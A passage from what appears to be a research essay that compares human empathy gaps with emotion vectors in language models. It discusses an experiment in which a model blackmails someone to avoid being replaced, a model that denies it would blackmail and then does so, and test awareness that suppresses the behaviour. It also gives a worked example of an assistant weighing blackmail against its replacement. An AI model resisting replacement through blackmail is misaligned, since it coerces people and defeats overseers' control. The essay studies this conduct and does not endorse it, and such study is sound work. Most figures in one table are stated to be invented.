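It is less clear that the variable lasts. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words. They also trained a classifier to detect a speaker's underlying emotion even when the speaker was hiding it or talking about something else. It picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But it barely responded to ordinary documents, and the passages it responded to most had little emotional content. The researchers suspect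 it had learned quirks of its training data. If the model keeps track of a character's mood, it may do so by looking back at the earlier text whenever the mood becomes relevant. A mood of this kind lasts only until the conversation ends.

None of this shows that the model feels anything, as Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge. Their evidence concerns what the model does, and it would be the same whether or not the model had experiences. Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, considers it debatable whether such findings can teach us about biological brains.

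*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) goes further and questions whether the vectors even work like emotions. It argues that emotions in animals reorganise attention, the speed of decisions and motivation, whereas the vectors only adjust the model's output. It adds that human emotions lack the uniform brain signatures that the vectors would suggest. But March and Gluth's participants took about as long to decide when hungry as when sated, so hunger would fail part of this test too, and failing it doesn't make the vectors unlike every human state.

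### Can an agent forecast its own hot states?

A homeostatic agent with access to its own reward formula can calculate what food will be worth when it is hungrier by putting a different hunger level into the formula. Its predictions put no weight α on its present tastes unless someone adds one. Yoshida and colleagues note that such an agent might be able to predict how its needs will develop, as people know roughly when they will next be hungry, while having little information about where to find food.

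The agent can still make other errors. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, it judges food by taste and smell, so it may want saccharin because it overestimates what saccharin will do for its body. It would make this mistake about the food whatever its internal state.

An agent that learns values from experience can also be ignorant of extreme states. One of Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents started 30 units from its set point and never got more than 40 units away in a million steps, because it learned to turn back early. Turning back helps it survive, but it never learned what anything is worth at 60 units, so its estimates there would be guesses. Ignorance can therefore produce an empathy gap in an agent, though it doesn't explain the gap in long-term heroin users.

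The obvious way to test a language model for an empathy gap is to ask what it would do in a situation and then put it in that situation. The results are hard to interpret because developers train models to give acceptable answers. A model might deny that it would ever blackmail anyone and then do so in 22% of runs. Its forecast would be false, but that wouldn't be enough to show an empathy gap, because the model might have been in the same state both times.

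As in the hunger experiments, the solution is to vary the agent's state during the forecast separately from its state during the task. A researcher could strengthen the "desperate" vector during the forecast, the task, both or neither. In the table below, 22% comes from the blackmail experiment and the other figures are invented.

| State when forecasting | State when acting | Forecast of blackmail | Actual blackmail |
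| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 12% | 22% |
| Desperate | Desperate | 50% | 60% |
| Ordinary | Desperate | 31% | 60% |

In this example, the model underestimates its tendency to blackmail by 10 points even when it is in the state it is forecasting. When it forecasts the desperate state from the ordinary one, its forecast is another 19 points too low. That is half of the 38-point difference between the forecasts made in matching states. Only this half is comparable to the third or so that hungry and sated people missed.

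It is also hard to keep a language model in a cold state while it forecasts a hot one. Telling someone about ice water doesn't chill her hand, but a model receives both a situation and a description of it as text. Sofroniew and colleagues found that a user's message about an eviction notice was enough to activate the "desperate" vector. A detailed question about the blackmail scenario may therefore put the model partly into the state it is supposed to forecast from outside, and make its forecasts look better than they would be in a calmer context.

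### A change of goals or a change of beliefs

When a prompt changes what a model does, it may have changed only the model's beliefs about its task, not its goals. Suppose an assistant assigns a penalty of 10 to being replaced and 6 to blackmailing someone, and blackmail would certainly prevent the replacement. If it puts the chance of being replaced at 50%, doing nothing has an expected penalty of 5, so it does nothing. If an email convinces it that the chance is 90%, the expected penalty of doing nothing rises to 9, so it resorts to blackmail. Its values are the same in both cases. Similarly, a shopper who hears that the shops will be closed tomorrow may buy more food without being any hungrier.

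Sofroniew and colleagues ran the blackmail experiment on an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the finished version was so aware of being tested that it didn't blackmail anyone in that scenario. The finished version's refusal might reflect better values or a belief that the emails were fake.

Some of the evidence from prompts doesn't separate the effect of an internal state from the effect of the facts in the prompt. Across six versions of the blackmail scenario, the model blackmailed more often in those that activated the "desperate" vector more. But the versions also gave the model different facts, which can justify different actions. In shard theory, an informal account of how training shapes an agent's values, context activates learned values, but a change in behaviour across contexts doesn't by itself show that different values were active.

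Strengthening a vector without changing the text is a better test, because the model reads the same emails each time. The problem remains, though, since a model with a stronger "desperate" vector may also conclude that its situation is worse than the emails suggest. The model might even be writing a different character. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to a novelist writing the part of the assistant, and a novelist can make a character desperate without changing her own goals.

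Ariely and Loewenstein asked aroused men about facts as well as choices. A researcher could likewise strengthen the "desperate" vector and ask the model how likely it is to be replaced, how much time it has left and whether the emails are real. If its answers stayed the same and it still blackmailed more often, a change in how it weighs its goals would be the more likely explanation. If it now answered that replacement was certain, a change of belief might be enough to explain the blackmail. Because the model's answers might not match what guides its choices, it would help to test its beliefs through its choices too, for example by checking whether it accepts worse odds on a bet that pays out only if it is replaced when the vector is strengthened.
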